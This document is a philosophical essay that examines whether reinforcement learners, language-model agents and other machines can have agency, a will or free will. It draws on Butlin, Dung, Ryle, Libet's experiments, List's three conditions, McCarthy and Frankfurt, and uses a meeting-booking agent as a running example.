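Because Butlin's view makes agency depend on a system's history, it also has an odd result. A second program trained merely to copy DQN's moves could play identically and yet not be an agent. Butlin accepts this, but anyone who identifies agents by what best predicts behaviour, as List does, will see no difference between the two. But Butlin's view would count a thermostat as an agent if it learned by Q-learning to start the boiler at six so that the room would be warm by seven. Butlin is describing minimal agency,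 however, and says that his account of goals does not cover what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires instead that an agent be able to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. The program in the corridor would fail this requirement because it stores only how good each action is, not where the action leads.

Butlin concluded in 2022 that models such as GPT-3 were not agents. In pretraining, a model's guess at the next word does not change the text it sees next, so it cannot learn to use its outputs to bring anything about. But the agents of 2026 are also trained by reward. If that training covers multi-step tasks, and a model asks colleagues to move appointments because such requests led to success in training, it seems to meet Butlin's condition. Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*,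 treats reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems, and illustrates this with a step-by-step answer to a puzzle about how many sisters a boy has.

### Degrees or a threshold

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and holds that systems which use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can, in a reasonable sense, act for reasons. Leonard Dung disagrees in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. He grants that such systems can be goal-directed in the sense that devaluation experiments test for, but argues that a person's motor system may also calculate outcomes the person knows nothing about, and that those calculations are not the person's reasons. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether less would be enough.

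For Dung, acting for reasons is only one of five dimensions of agency, and a system can score high on some and low on others:

- Goal-directedness in its minimal form means that a system keeps seeking certain states, and that attributing goals to it helps to predict it. All living things have this, and so do chess programs and large language models.
- Autonomy begins with starting one's own behaviour and increases with learning. Animals and game-playing programs have some, but ChatGPT waits for a prompt.
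- Efficacy means affecting the world without someone else's help. A language model that only produces text has none, and a program in a video game has a little.
- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to what actions lead to. Reinforcement learners and intelligent animals, such as scrub jays, have this.
- Intentionality is Dung's name for acting for reasons. Humans have it, and perhaps some intelligent animals do.

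Dung says that one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. He does not discuss thermostats, but by his definitions an ordinary one seems to have more autonomy and efficacy than a chatbot without tools, since it switches itself on and heats a real room. Giving the chatbot a calendar raises its efficacy, and a timer that starts it every morning would arguably give it some autonomy, but a timer probably doesn't bring anything closer to having a will. Dung also accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency, though it seems more accurate to say that they have lost power over their surroundings.

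van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want a threshold, because people treat an agent differently from a thing that merely has some agent-like qualities. We rely on machines, they say, but we don't trust them. They take humans and higher animals as their models and require that what an agent does depend on three things: what it has learned as an individual, a set of abilities it can extend, and its environment. Its actions must change these in turn, and it must be able to form goals beyond those it started with. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may go on to try cracking open whatever it finds.

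Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this to two systems from 2023. Coscientist, a language model with tools, can search the web, write code and run chemical experiments. They consider it closer to a tool, because it has a fixed set of four modules and keeps nothing from one experiment to the next. The other is a simulated town whose characters each use a language model and a growing record of their experiences. One character, Isabella, was prompted to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters could count as genuine agents within the simulation, although the researchers who made them claimed only that they were believable.

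They propose a real artificial agent that combines that kind of memory with Coscientist's tools and the ability to write new ones. They expected that systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their paper appeared. An agent that books meetings, keeps notes from week to week and writes its own scripts comes close to meeting them, but it would also have to form new goals.

However, memory seems too strict a requirement for action. A man who can no longer form lasting memories can still make a cup of tea. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also don't explain how anything can be "up to" an agent, the idea they start from. They describe what limits and shapes an agent's options but set aside the inner processes by which it settles on one.

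Applied to the three cases, the tests give different results:

| Test | Thermostat | Blue tit's first nest | Meeting-booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fitting belief and desire cause the act | No | No, if beliefs need language | Disputed |
| It knows what it is doing without observing itself | No | Possibly | Doubtful |
| It guides its own movement or output | No | Yes | Yes, while it is running |
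| It coordinates itself as a whole organism | No | Yes | No |
| It has plans that resist reconsideration | No | Unknown | Partly |
| Its own learning gave an inner state control | No | Only for what she has learned | Yes |
| It learned the behaviour for its later effects | No | Only for what she has learned | Yes, after suitable training |
| It has some degree of goal-directedness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
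| It has its own history, extendable abilities and new goals | No | Probably | Only in some designs |

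## Does a will need deliberation or consciousness?

People who deny that a bird or a machine has a will often say that it does not contemplate what it does. They could mean that it does not deliberate, or think over what to do, or that it is not conscious of doing it. Either can occur without the other. A driver on a familiar road may be aware of changing gear without having deliberated about it. Someone who goes to bed undecided between two flats may wake up with her mind made up, which suggests that something in her compared them without her awareness.

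### Ryle's regress

Aristotle remarked that art does not deliberate. Ryle went further in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) and argued that willed acts cannot all begin with a mental act. He was attacking a popular theory that an act is voluntary because a mental act of willing, called a volition, causes it. On this theory, a man who voluntarily pulls a trigger first performs a volition, which makes his finger move.

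Ryle asked whether the volition itself is voluntary. If a man could not help willing to pull a trigger, it would be absurd to call his pulling it voluntary. If the volition is voluntary, the theory requires an earlier volition to make it so, and so on without end. A defender could reply that volitions are neither voluntary nor involuntary. Ryle thought that they would then be neither virtuous nor wicked, which would be a problem for moralists who base praise and blame on them.

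*The Concept of Mind* applies the same argument to choosing. Deliberating and settling on an option can themselves be voluntary. If an act were voluntary only because a choice came before it, that choice would therefore need an earlier choice. People also do most voluntary acts without first being undecided. A woman who answers her phone has usually not considered letting it ring.

The regress refutes only the claim that every willed act needs an earlier willed act. The desire and belief in Davidson's theory, for example, are states a person is in, not acts he performs, so nothing has to make them voluntary. The regress therefore does not prove Ryle's conclusion that what makes a movement voluntary is not a question about causes. It does show that not every willed act can require forethought, because deliberating is also an act and at some point has to begin without earlier deliberation.

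Ryle looked instead at how people do things. A careful driver has not imagined a runaway donkey, but he is prepared for one, and his readiness affects how he handles the controls even when nothing is going wrong. For Ryle, driving carefully is one activity done in a certain way, rather than driving plus a separate activity of thinking. By this standard, we should ask what range of events a creature or machine is ready for, which for a thermostat is only changes in temperature.

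### Typing and driving

Skilled action is the best everyday evidence for Ryle's view. In *Dual-System Theory and the Role of Consciousness in Intentional Action*, Schlosser describes a common theory in psychology that distinguishes fast, automatic processes from slow, effortful ones. Typing a word and driving a car become automatic with practice. Schlosser cites a 1998 estimate that people consciously control only about 5% of their behaviour. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this precisely, but if an act had to be under conscious control to be willed, very little of what people do would be willed.

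Many philosophers avoid this result by requiring only that the person could become aware of her intention. In Davidson's example, a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste may be thinking about something else, but she could say what she was doing if asked. Schlosser adds that automatic behaviour can be intentional because of how the habit formed. For example, a driver who now changes gear without noticing once had to learn to do it on purpose.

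A blue tit building her first nest has no such history of practice, and nobody can ask her what she intends. A language model's training is not deliberate practice either, because the training procedure changes the model's parameters without the model deciding to learn anything. However, developers can train a model to immediately give answers that it previously reached through long written reasoning. If the original reasoning was deliberation, this is somewhat like a learner driver's effort turning into habit.

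### The ability to step back

Some philosophers accept that willed acts often involve no reflection, but hold that only a creature able to reflect can perform them. John McDowell discusses an animal that flees from danger. The danger is in one sense its reason for fleeing, but the animal cannot step back from the urge to flee and ask whether to follow it. A human being can, and McDowell thinks this ability makes a difference even when she runs without thinking, because she may still be responding to the danger as a reason. Aquinas made a similar point about the sheep, which cannot assess its own judgement of the wolf.

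This view gives a good account of the typist. She does not reflect on each letter, but she would stop if she realised that the email was going to the wrong person. The view also avoids Ryle's regress, since it requires an ability rather than an earlier act. But she cannot always deliberate about whether to deliberate, so she must have some unreflective sense of when reflection is needed. The view therefore still depends on unreflective responses being good ones. It also gives an odd result for small children. A two-year-old who throws her spoon on the floor for the third time while watching her father's face can hardly assess her reasons, but few parents would doubt that she is doing it on purpose.

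If a will requires the ability to question one's own urges, a nesting blue tit probably lacks one. She may drop her moss when a cat appears, but this shows only that fear can be stronger than the urge to build. Nobody has shown that she can treat the urge itself as something to accept or reject.

A language model can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate steps first. These steps become part of its input and can change the answer. For example, an agent that is about to offer Thursday may write that Thursday is a public holiday and offer Friday instead. Although this looks like stepping back, the model produces each word of the reasoning by the same kind of calculation it would use for an immediate answer. If an immediate answer cannot be willed because no reasoning came before it, then neither can the first words of the reasoning.

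Written reasoning is therefore a poor test of whether a model has a will. If the ability to reconsider is what matters, a model that answers immediately could be like the typist, as long as it would stop when something was wrong. A model could also write at length when its answer was fixed before it started, so that the written reasoning changed nothing. Experiments on what happens inside the model are needed to distinguish these cases.

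### Libet's clock

Even in people, consciousness may come too late to start an action. In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to watch a dot moving round a clock face and to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards, each person reported where the dot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that precedes movements people start themselves.

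On average, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and participants reported wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* puts the gap at about 350 milliseconds, and *Decoding time from space*, a review of clock methods like Libet's, puts it at about 300 or more. Many people concluded that the brain starts an action before the person consciously decides on it, and some concluded that free will is an illusion.

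Libet did not go that far, because he thought that a person who became aware of the urge still had time to veto the movement. But a veto is also something a person does, so unconscious brain activity might start that too. Libet had to suppose that it might not, and his experiment did not show this. This problem is much like the one Ryle raised for volitions.

The larger problem is what the readiness potential measures. In 2012 the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and two colleagues proposed that much of it might not be preparation for a movement at all. They modelled brain activity as a quantity *x* that drifts up and down and sets off a movement when it reaches a threshold. In each short period Δ*t*, it changes by:

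(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + random noise

Here *I* is a weak, constant push from the instruction to move at some point, and *k* is a leak that pulls the activity back down. If *I* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, then without noise *x* would settle at 0.2, where the push and the leak balance. If the threshold is 0.3, only a run of upward noise can set off a movement.

Researchers find the readiness potential by averaging many trials, aligned at the moment of movement. In the model, each trial ends with a climb to the threshold, so the average rises smoothly even though there was no decision to move half a second earlier. Similarly, averaging a share's price over the days before each of its record highs would show a rise, even if the price had moved at random.

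Schurger and his colleagues tested this by sometimes interrupting people with a click, a signal to move as quickly as they could. In the trials with the fastest responses, brain activity was already drifting in the direction of the readiness potential before the click. People could not have been preparing for the click, because they could not predict it, so the drift looks like background activity that happened to be near the threshold.

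On this account, the brain commits to moving much later than Libet thought, at about the time people report wanting to move. This removes the evidence that the decision comes well before awareness, but it does not show that awareness causes the movement, since crossing the threshold could produce both.

More recent experiments have not settled the matter. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, probed people about their intentions and found that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. This fits both Schurger's account, in which there is nothing yet to be aware of, and Libet's, in which the preparation is unconscious. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, found that moderately altering people's bodily feedback makes no difference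 in a Libet-style task, though larger changes might.

Libet's task also leaves out much of what people mean by willing. *Action fluency and conscious intention* notes that psychologists have no agreed definition of volition and describes a proposal that combines four features: the agent is conscious of the action, the action is spontaneous or new, nothing outside the agent immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Flexing a finger in the laboratory is spontaneous, but there is no reason to do it now instead of two seconds later.

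Brain activity may be different when people have a reason for their choice. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. The readiness potential was largely absent when the choice decided which charity could receive a large donation, but it appeared as usual when both charities would get the same amount whatever the person chose.

*The performance of mind* points out that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, since they had agreed to do the task. Only their awareness of the exact moment came late. A woman who decides on Monday to take Friday's train makes a conscious decision too, even if she isn't aware of the instant she begins to lift her suitcase.

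So these experiments do not show that conscious decisions are useless. But if the woman lifts her suitcase willingly, a will does not need a conscious decision right before every movement. A machine does not lack a will just because no such decision comes before each of its outputs, though it might still lack one because it never experiences anything.

### Could something without experience have a will?

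List thinks that a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing, could have free will. His three conditions for free will concern what explains a system's behaviour, which others can investigate from the outside, whereas consciousness concerns the system's own point of view. He also thinks that a machine that had experiences but controlled nothing would be conscious without having free will. He does not require deliberation either, since he allows the weighing of options to be fast and instinctive.

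This conclusion depends partly on how List defines his terms. He prefers "thin" definitions with as few built-in assumptions as possible, and he grants that free will would require consciousness if acting on intentions did.

The American philosopher John Searle argued that an unconscious state can be a genuine belief or intention only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. One of his reasons was that people want things under a particular description. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O if she does not know that they are the same. Searle thought that no facts about behaviour could distinguish the two desires, since anything she does to get water also gets her H₂O.

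But behaviour can distinguish a desire for water from a desire for H₂O. Someone who wants water and knows no chemistry will reach for a bottle labelled "water" and may hesitate over one labelled "H₂O". Searle could reply that her hesitation is only evidence of the desire, not the desire itself. He would then need another reason to think the desire consists in something conscious, particularly as he accepts that people have desires while they are not aware of them.

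Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, makes the narrower claim in "Moral zombies" (2021) that algorithms cannot be morally responsible because they do not feel. She thinks that understanding what it means to hurt somebody requires knowing what pain is like, and that for a system that feels nothing, values can only be items on a list with numbers attached. This is a strong objection to blaming a machine for cruelty. But people born unable to feel physical pain can learn not to hurt others, although they do know other kinds of suffering. Even if Véliz is right about moral reasons, an agent would not need to understand pain to choose Thursday for a meeting because everyone is free.

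Nahmias, Allen and Loveall argue in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* that a free agent must care about what happens, and that nothing can matter to something that cannot feel satisfaction or disappointment. They accept that a robot without feelings might still behave much as people do, weigh its options and reason in complex ways, but they think it would not care how things turned out. Their argument is about free will, but it applies to ordinary choices too.

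Whether an agent has feelings bears on whether it can choose for reasons, because choosing for reasons requires aims of its own. If a meeting falls through, a person who wanted it is disappointed, while an agent without experience just looks for another time. Still, people don't have feelings about every aim. A woman may choose the quicker queue at the post office without caring much, and the choice is still hers. Feeling seems to matter more to how well a life goes than to whether someone has made a choice.

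*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List on related grounds. It distinguishes pursuing fixed ends flexibly, which present AI systems can do, from revising one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. It holds that only the second is free will in the strong sense, and that it requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride. The distinction is reasonable, since revising one's goals comes close to governing one's own motives and flexibility alone does not. But the claim that only a feeling creature could revise its goals needs a separate argument, because a system might adjust some of its goals to fit others without feeling anything.

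Part of this dispute is about words. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) discusses a similar objection, that a robot without sensations could not mean what it says because it would never feel that it meant it. It replies that anyone can define "means what it says" to require feeling, but that people would still act on the robot's words if they proved reliable. Someone could likewise reserve "will" for conscious beings. That decision would not change how well the robot's aims explain its behavior, though it could reasonably affect whether people blame the robot.

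### What people say about robots

Several researchers have asked ordinary people instead. Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, gave people short stories and asked how far they agreed that a character had acted of his own free will. In two experiments, a man called Jim punches someone in a bar. Jim either can or cannot consciously see his victim in the first experiment, and either can or cannot consciously control his hand in the second. In the third experiment, 179 adults read about a humanoid robot called Sal, who finds a wallet and either returns or steals it. Some read that Sal was conscious, and others that he behaved just like a human but was not conscious.

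The table gives average ratings on a six-point scale, where higher numbers mean more agreement. The ranges cover versions of the story in which violence did or did not suit Jim's character.

| Story | With consciousness | Without consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Jim's awareness of his victim | 5.06 to 5.64 | 4.17 to 4.21 |
| Jim's control of his hand | 5.37 to 5.80 | 2.14 to 2.91 |
| Sal the robot | 4.98 | 2.97 |

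It made no difference whether Sal returned the wallet or stole it. Ratings of whether he had decided to do it followed the same pattern, so participants were not just denying the unconscious robot free will in some grand sense. But the first experiment shows that many people can accept that someone made a decision without awareness. Of the 59 participants who understood that Jim was unaware of punching the man, 21 still agreed that he had decided to do it.

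Nahmias and colleagues ran two similar studies with American students. In the first, which analyzed responses from 324 students, some read about robots and others about humans who behaved in the same ways. The students attributed less free will to the robots than to the humans. Whether the robots had learned their skills or been programmed with them made no difference, although Dretske and Butlin both think learning matters for agency.

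In the second study, 278 students read about robots that either had conscious experiences or only appeared to. They rated the conscious robots higher for free will, but the difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.05), and ratings for moral responsibility did not differ significantly. Students who credited the robots with more emotion also credited them with more free will, and this accounted for the whole effect of consciousness. Crediting them with sensations such as smell did not have the same effect. Nahmias and colleagues take this as support for their view that free agents must care. The support is modest because the students rated emotion and free will in the same questionnaire, and those who tended to give robots high ratings may have done so on both questions.

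The results of such studies are weaker than *The Pragmatist Approach* suggests. It describes them as showing that people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume the robots are conscious. In Shepherd's experiment, whether the robot was described as conscious or unconscious accounted for about 34% of the variation in free-will ratings, but the statistics that Nahmias and colleagues report imply a figure of only about 1%.

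The wording may explain some of this gap. Shepherd told participants that the unconscious robots felt nothing and did not "*consciously* deliberate about what to do", while Nahmias and colleagues mentioned only experiences. Shepherd's participants could therefore have been reacting to the lack of deliberation and not to the lack of feeling. One of the dictionary definitions of "conscious" in Sytsma and Snater's *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"* is "deliberate; intentional", so someone who reads that a robot is not conscious may take this to mean that it does nothing on purpose.

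Better wording would give a clearer picture of what people think, but people could still be wrong. Most have never met a robot like Sal, and their judgements may come from films or from experience with much simpler machines. Shepherd asks philosophers who depart from popular opinion about free will to justify doing so, but he does not claim that popular opinion determines the truth. List gives a reason for defining free will without consciousness, but he does not explain why so many people connect the two.

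## Can a programmed system make a genuine choice?

Suppose the meeting-booking agent finds that everyone is free on both Tuesday and Thursday, and it offers Thursday. A sceptic can object that it never had a choice, because its input, the model's parameters and the output of a random-number generator together fixed what it would write. If all three were the same on another run, it would write "Thursday" again. On this view, we talk about its options only because we don't know its state well enough.

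The sceptic is right about how computers work, but something similar may be true of people. Determinism is the view that the state of the world at any time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Nobody knows whether it is true. In a Brains Blog post, *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List explains that the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics leaves some events open, while other interpretations suppose hidden variables that settle them in advance. If a fixed next state rules out choice, physicists could one day discover that nobody has ever chosen anything. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, imagines a scientific journal reporting next week that the universe is deterministic. He thinks it would be an overreaction to stop deliberating or to release all murderers from prison.

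Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even in a deterministic world. In a survey that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. If they are right, the sceptic needs to find some other difference between the agent and a person.

### "I can, but I won't"

McCarthy (2000), one of the founders of AI research, was a compatibilist who thought that useful robots would need some free will. He credited the phrase "I can, but I won't" to Sarah McCarthy, aged four, and thought that a fairly simple computer system could also represent that it can do something but won't.

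McCarthy's main example is a chess program. It lists the legal moves, tries and scores each one, and plays the move with the highest score. Suppose moving a knight scores 1.2, castling 0.8, and a queen move that allows checkmate −100. The program can move the queen, in the sense that the move is legal and available, but it won't. McCarthy ascribes a little free will to the program because it considers alternatives, and none to a car, which doesn't.

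To show that "can but won't" makes sense in a deterministic system, McCarthy describes simple machines that send each other signals. To find out what one machine can produce, we imagine cutting its output wires and sending signals down them ourselves. If some sequence of signals would produce a given result, the machine can produce it.

In his example, a counter starts at 0 and adds up whatever it receives. Machine 1 sends it a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step, so the counter goes to 2, then 3, and never shows 1. Machine 1 could have made it show 1 by sending a 1 at the first step. Machine 3 could not, because it can only add to the total and the 2 from Machine 1 would have arrived anyway. Although the system is deterministic, there is a real difference between not doing something that was possible, as Machine 1 did, and being unable to do it, as Machine 3 was.

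Whether a man can do something depends on where we draw the boundary between him and his environment. If we draw it at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some movements of his joints would get him over it. If we draw it at his nerves, the limits of his muscles count and he can't make the jump, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never tried. If we draw it further in, where he makes decisions, he can't ring the President's secret number because he doesn't know it, though he could dial the digits if somebody read them out. McCarthy thought that each of these senses of "can" was useful and that we shouldn't look for a single best one.

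Even a thermostat meets this definition of "can". If we cut its wire and supplied the signal ourselves, some signal would turn on the heating in a hot room, so the thermostat can turn it on but won't. McCarthy's reason for excluding the car is therefore more useful than his definition. The chess program works out what would follow from moves it never plays, and the results affect what it does play, whereas the thermostat never works out what would happen if it left the heating off.

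McCarthy also distinguished having choices from knowing that one has them. Ordinary chess programs score moves one at a time and have little information about their options as a set. A human player notices when a position is "cramped", with few moves that aren't disastrous, and may try to cramp an opponent. McCarthy wanted robots that could notice they had too few options and arrange to have more next time. A meeting-booking agent would do this if it asked everyone to keep two afternoons free next month.

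### List's three conditions

For List, considering alternatives is not enough. He thinks a system has free will if, and only if, it meets three conditions, which he allows may need some fine-tuning:

- Intentional agency: it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how things should be or rank the possibilities.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
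- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

Language models give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded, which counts against their having stable beliefs. Drawing on the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, List replies that a system trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He treats whether this happens as largely an empirical question.

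He argues that being an agent involves having alternatives. When a political scientist explains why somebody voted for one party, she assumes that the voter compared the parties and could have picked another. We also usually ask why an agent did one thing rather than another, such as why it offered Thursday rather than Tuesday. So when we explain an action by the agent's goals, we assume that the agent had alternatives. This doesn't settle whether a given program actually has them.

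List's condition of causal control has a more exact test. A mental state makes the difference to an action if two things are true:

1. Without that state, the person would not perform the action.
2. With that state, in other similar circumstances, the person would still perform it.

List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would have kept his arm down if he hadn't intended to vote "yes", and given that intention, he would still have raised it in slightly different circumstances, such as sitting in another chair. The movement depended less on the precise state of his neurons. If a few had fired differently, he would probably still have intended to vote "yes" and raised his arm. The intention therefore explains the movement better than the precise neural state does, even though the intention consists in some state of the brain.

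A researcher could apply both tests to the meeting-booking agent. She would delete the request for a meeting and check that the agent books nothing. Then she would restore the request and change something irrelevant, such as the order of the colleagues' names. If the agent still books the meeting but on a different day, the goal controls whether there is a meeting but not when it is.

The thermostat passes both tests. If the dial had been at 10 degrees, the heating would have stayed off, and at 20 degrees it would have come on in any similarly cold room. Causal control alone is therefore not enough to show that a system makes choices, and List does not claim that it is.

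Like Dennett, List judges whether a system meets such conditions by how well they explain its behaviour. But Dennett sometimes treats successful prediction as what makes something an agent, whereas List treats it only as evidence. List compares it to a driving licence, which is good evidence that someone can drive but is not what makes her able to. Some people who can drive have no licence, and by the same reasoning a system could be an agent before anyone found it useful to explain it as one.

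### One physical future, two possible actions

The condition about alternatives seems the hardest for a program to meet. Some compatibilists say that a person could have done otherwise if she would have succeeded had she tried. List thinks this is too weak, because it would imply that a man has alternatives even when an obsession makes him unable to try anything else. McCarthy's cut-wire test has the same weakness, since it shows what other signals would achieve even if the machine could never send them. List requires that it be genuinely possible for the agent to do something else.

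He thinks this is consistent with physics allowing only one future, because we can describe the same system in more or less detail. Suppose that an agent can be in any of four fine-grained states, each of which has exactly one successor:

| Fine-grained state now | Only possible successor | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A | E | Offers Thursday |
| B | F | Offers Thursday |
| C | G | Offers Tuesday |
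| D | H | Offers Tuesday |

Anyone who knows that the agent is in state C can predict that it will offer Tuesday. But suppose that A, B, C and D are all ways of being in one coarse state, "wants a meeting this week and knows that both days are free", from which the agent may offer either day. Both descriptions are true of the same system, but only the fine-grained one is deterministic.

List's own model has more states and several steps, and which futures are possible depends on the past. A future counts as possible at a given moment if some lawful history matches the actual one up to then and continues into that future. Only one history matches the actual one in fine detail, but several can match it in a coarse description, because histories that have looked the same so far at that level may have differed in detail.

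List argues that what an agent can do depends on the coarse description, because we explain actions at that level. When we say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, we mean that this was possible given his capacities as an agent, not given the position of every particle in Rome.

Many readers will suspect that the future seems open only because we don't know enough. Jesús Zamora, in a comment on the Brains Blog, compares this to a weather report. Even a very detailed report may not settle whether it will rain tomorrow, but nobody concludes that the atmosphere has several real futures, because the report is just incomplete. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) argues that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents, using assumptions he attributes to List. List himself says that a successful argument of this kind would refute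 him.

List replies that coarse-grained openness means only that the coarse state allows more than one next coarse state, which remains true whatever the particles do. He adds that there may be no most detailed level to appeal to. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels that alternate between deterministic and indeterministic is at least coherent.

This defends the definition, but the weather still satisfies it. If tomorrow's rain is open in the same sense as the agent's choice of Thursday, openness alone does not make something a choice. List can accept this, because the atmosphere has no beliefs or goals and so fails his other conditions. The alternatives in the table count as options only if the agent represents them and its goals affect which one it takes.

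In an actual agent, the four states might differ only in the random-number generator. The agent would then offer Thursday in states A and B by luck. List considers a similar objection about people, that if someone's character and beliefs leave two acts open, the one she performs looks like a fluke. He answers by separating what is possible for a person from what she has reason to do. Martin Luther, refusing to take back his criticism of the Church, supposedly said that he could do no other. List thinks Luther could have taken it back, but not without betraying his convictions, so refusing was the only option he could fully endorse.

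That answer works well for Luther because he had a strong reason to refuse. If the agent's aims favour neither day, that answer can't explain why the agent offered Thursday, though it can explain why the agent didn't offer Sunday at midnight, which was also possible.

### Are alternatives needed at all?

In "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969), Frankfurt argued that someone can be responsible for an act even if he could not have avoided it. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not interfere, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will make him decide in favour. Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

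A programmer could build such a case. Suppose the software around the meeting-booking agent moves any booking for another day to Thursday. The agent compares the two days, finds that Maria prefers Thursday, and books it, so the software changes nothing. If the booking would have been a choice without the software, it is hard to see why it should stop being one because of software that did nothing.

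Incompatibilists, who think free will requires that determinism be false, have a good reply to Frankfurt. Black must be able to tell what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign, such as a blush, guarantees the decision, the decision was already settled, and an incompatibilist won't agree that Jones was free. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still decide otherwise. Robert Kane and David Widerker have both made this argument.

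Their underlying worry is that Jones controls neither what happened before his birth nor the laws of nature, so if these together settle what he does, it is hard to see how his action is up to him. *No Easy Compatibilism* describes how some compatibilists respond by denying that the past or the laws are fixed in the relevant sense, and notes that many philosophers find this denial unacceptable.

This is a serious argument about ultimate responsibility, but it gives no special reason to doubt that machines can choose, since it would apply equally to people in a deterministic world. It also concerns free will more than choice. If choosing means settling on an option because of how it compares with others, Jones chose, and Black's presence doesn't change that. Even a convinced incompatibilist can distinguish someone who compares two flats from someone who signs the first lease put in front of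 her.

List nonetheless insists that free will requires alternatives, because he thinks a version without them is "watered-down". He suggests distinguishing between limits that come from an agent's surroundings and those that come from its own state. Jones's limits come from Black, while a compulsive hand-washer's come from within and seem more damaging to free will.

### What randomness adds

An incompatibilist might think that a language model has an advantage here, since it draws its words at random. How random the draw is depends on a setting called temperature. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

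new probability of a word = *p*^(1/*T*) ÷ the sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all words

Suppose the model gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.6 and "Tuesday" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares both numbers to get 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. At 2, it takes their square roots, which rescale to about 0.55 and 0.45. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software takes the most probable word instead, which is "Thursday" every time.

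Randomness doesn't give the agent more choice, since a very high temperature would make it book days almost regardless of who was free. The draw also usually isn't random in the incompatibilist's sense. A typical random-number generator is a deterministic program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. McCarthy agreed with those who say that adding probability, quantum effects or chaos makes no difference to free will. He remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices, but not whatever freedom quantum mechanics might provide.

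Randomness doesn't rule out choice either. A woman who likes two restaurants equally may toss a coin, having already rejected the one that made her ill. The coin settles only what her preferences left open. Similarly, an agent scheduling a meeting could rule out every hour when somebody is busy and pick at random from the rest, which is quite different from picking any hour of the week at random.

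Predictability is also compatible with choice. List prefers non-alcoholic drinks, and his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant because they know his reasons, but he still chooses it. An agent that always offers Thursday because only Thursday suits everyone could be predictable in the same way.

*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) tests whether a language model, made deterministic by setting its temperature to zero, can show compatibilist free will. Porter gave models moral dilemmas, then introduced complications such as a personal relationship or social pressure. When the models revised their judgements or corrected inconsistencies, Porter counted this as responsiveness to reasons, and so a form of free will. Judgements that never changed would have counted against the hypothesis.

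A deterministic system can respond to reasons, but this test is too easy to pass, since irrelevant changes to the input can also change a language model's output. A better comparison would add a morally relevant fact in some trials and an irrelevant one, such as the colour of a coat, in others. Porter also describes models as experiencing psychological discomfort when they notice inconsistencies, but a revised answer can't show that.

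### Voyager and an imaginary drone

The Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Martela (2025) claims in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that some AI agents already have what he calls functional free will. He uses the same three conditions as List. One of his two examples is Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft. *Voyager*, the paper that introduced the agent, describes how the language model GPT-4 proposes the agent's next task without human intervention and writes programs to carry it out. The agent stores programs as skills and combines them into more complicated ones.

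The other example is "Spitenik", an imaginary killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela thinks the two cases apply broadly to current language-model agents. He says we need to assume these agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* he says we can't avoid attributing free will to anything that meets the three conditions.

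Voyager is a better example than the chess program in one respect, because it settles on tasks as well as moves. Suppose it proposes to mine iron, finds that its pickaxe is too weak, and makes a better one first. The task explains why it made the pickaxe, and with a different task it might have gone fishing. This is some evidence of goals and control, but weaker evidence that we *need* to assume free will, since people can read both the task and the stored program. We can explain Voyager's mining by its current task without saying that it could have proposed something else.

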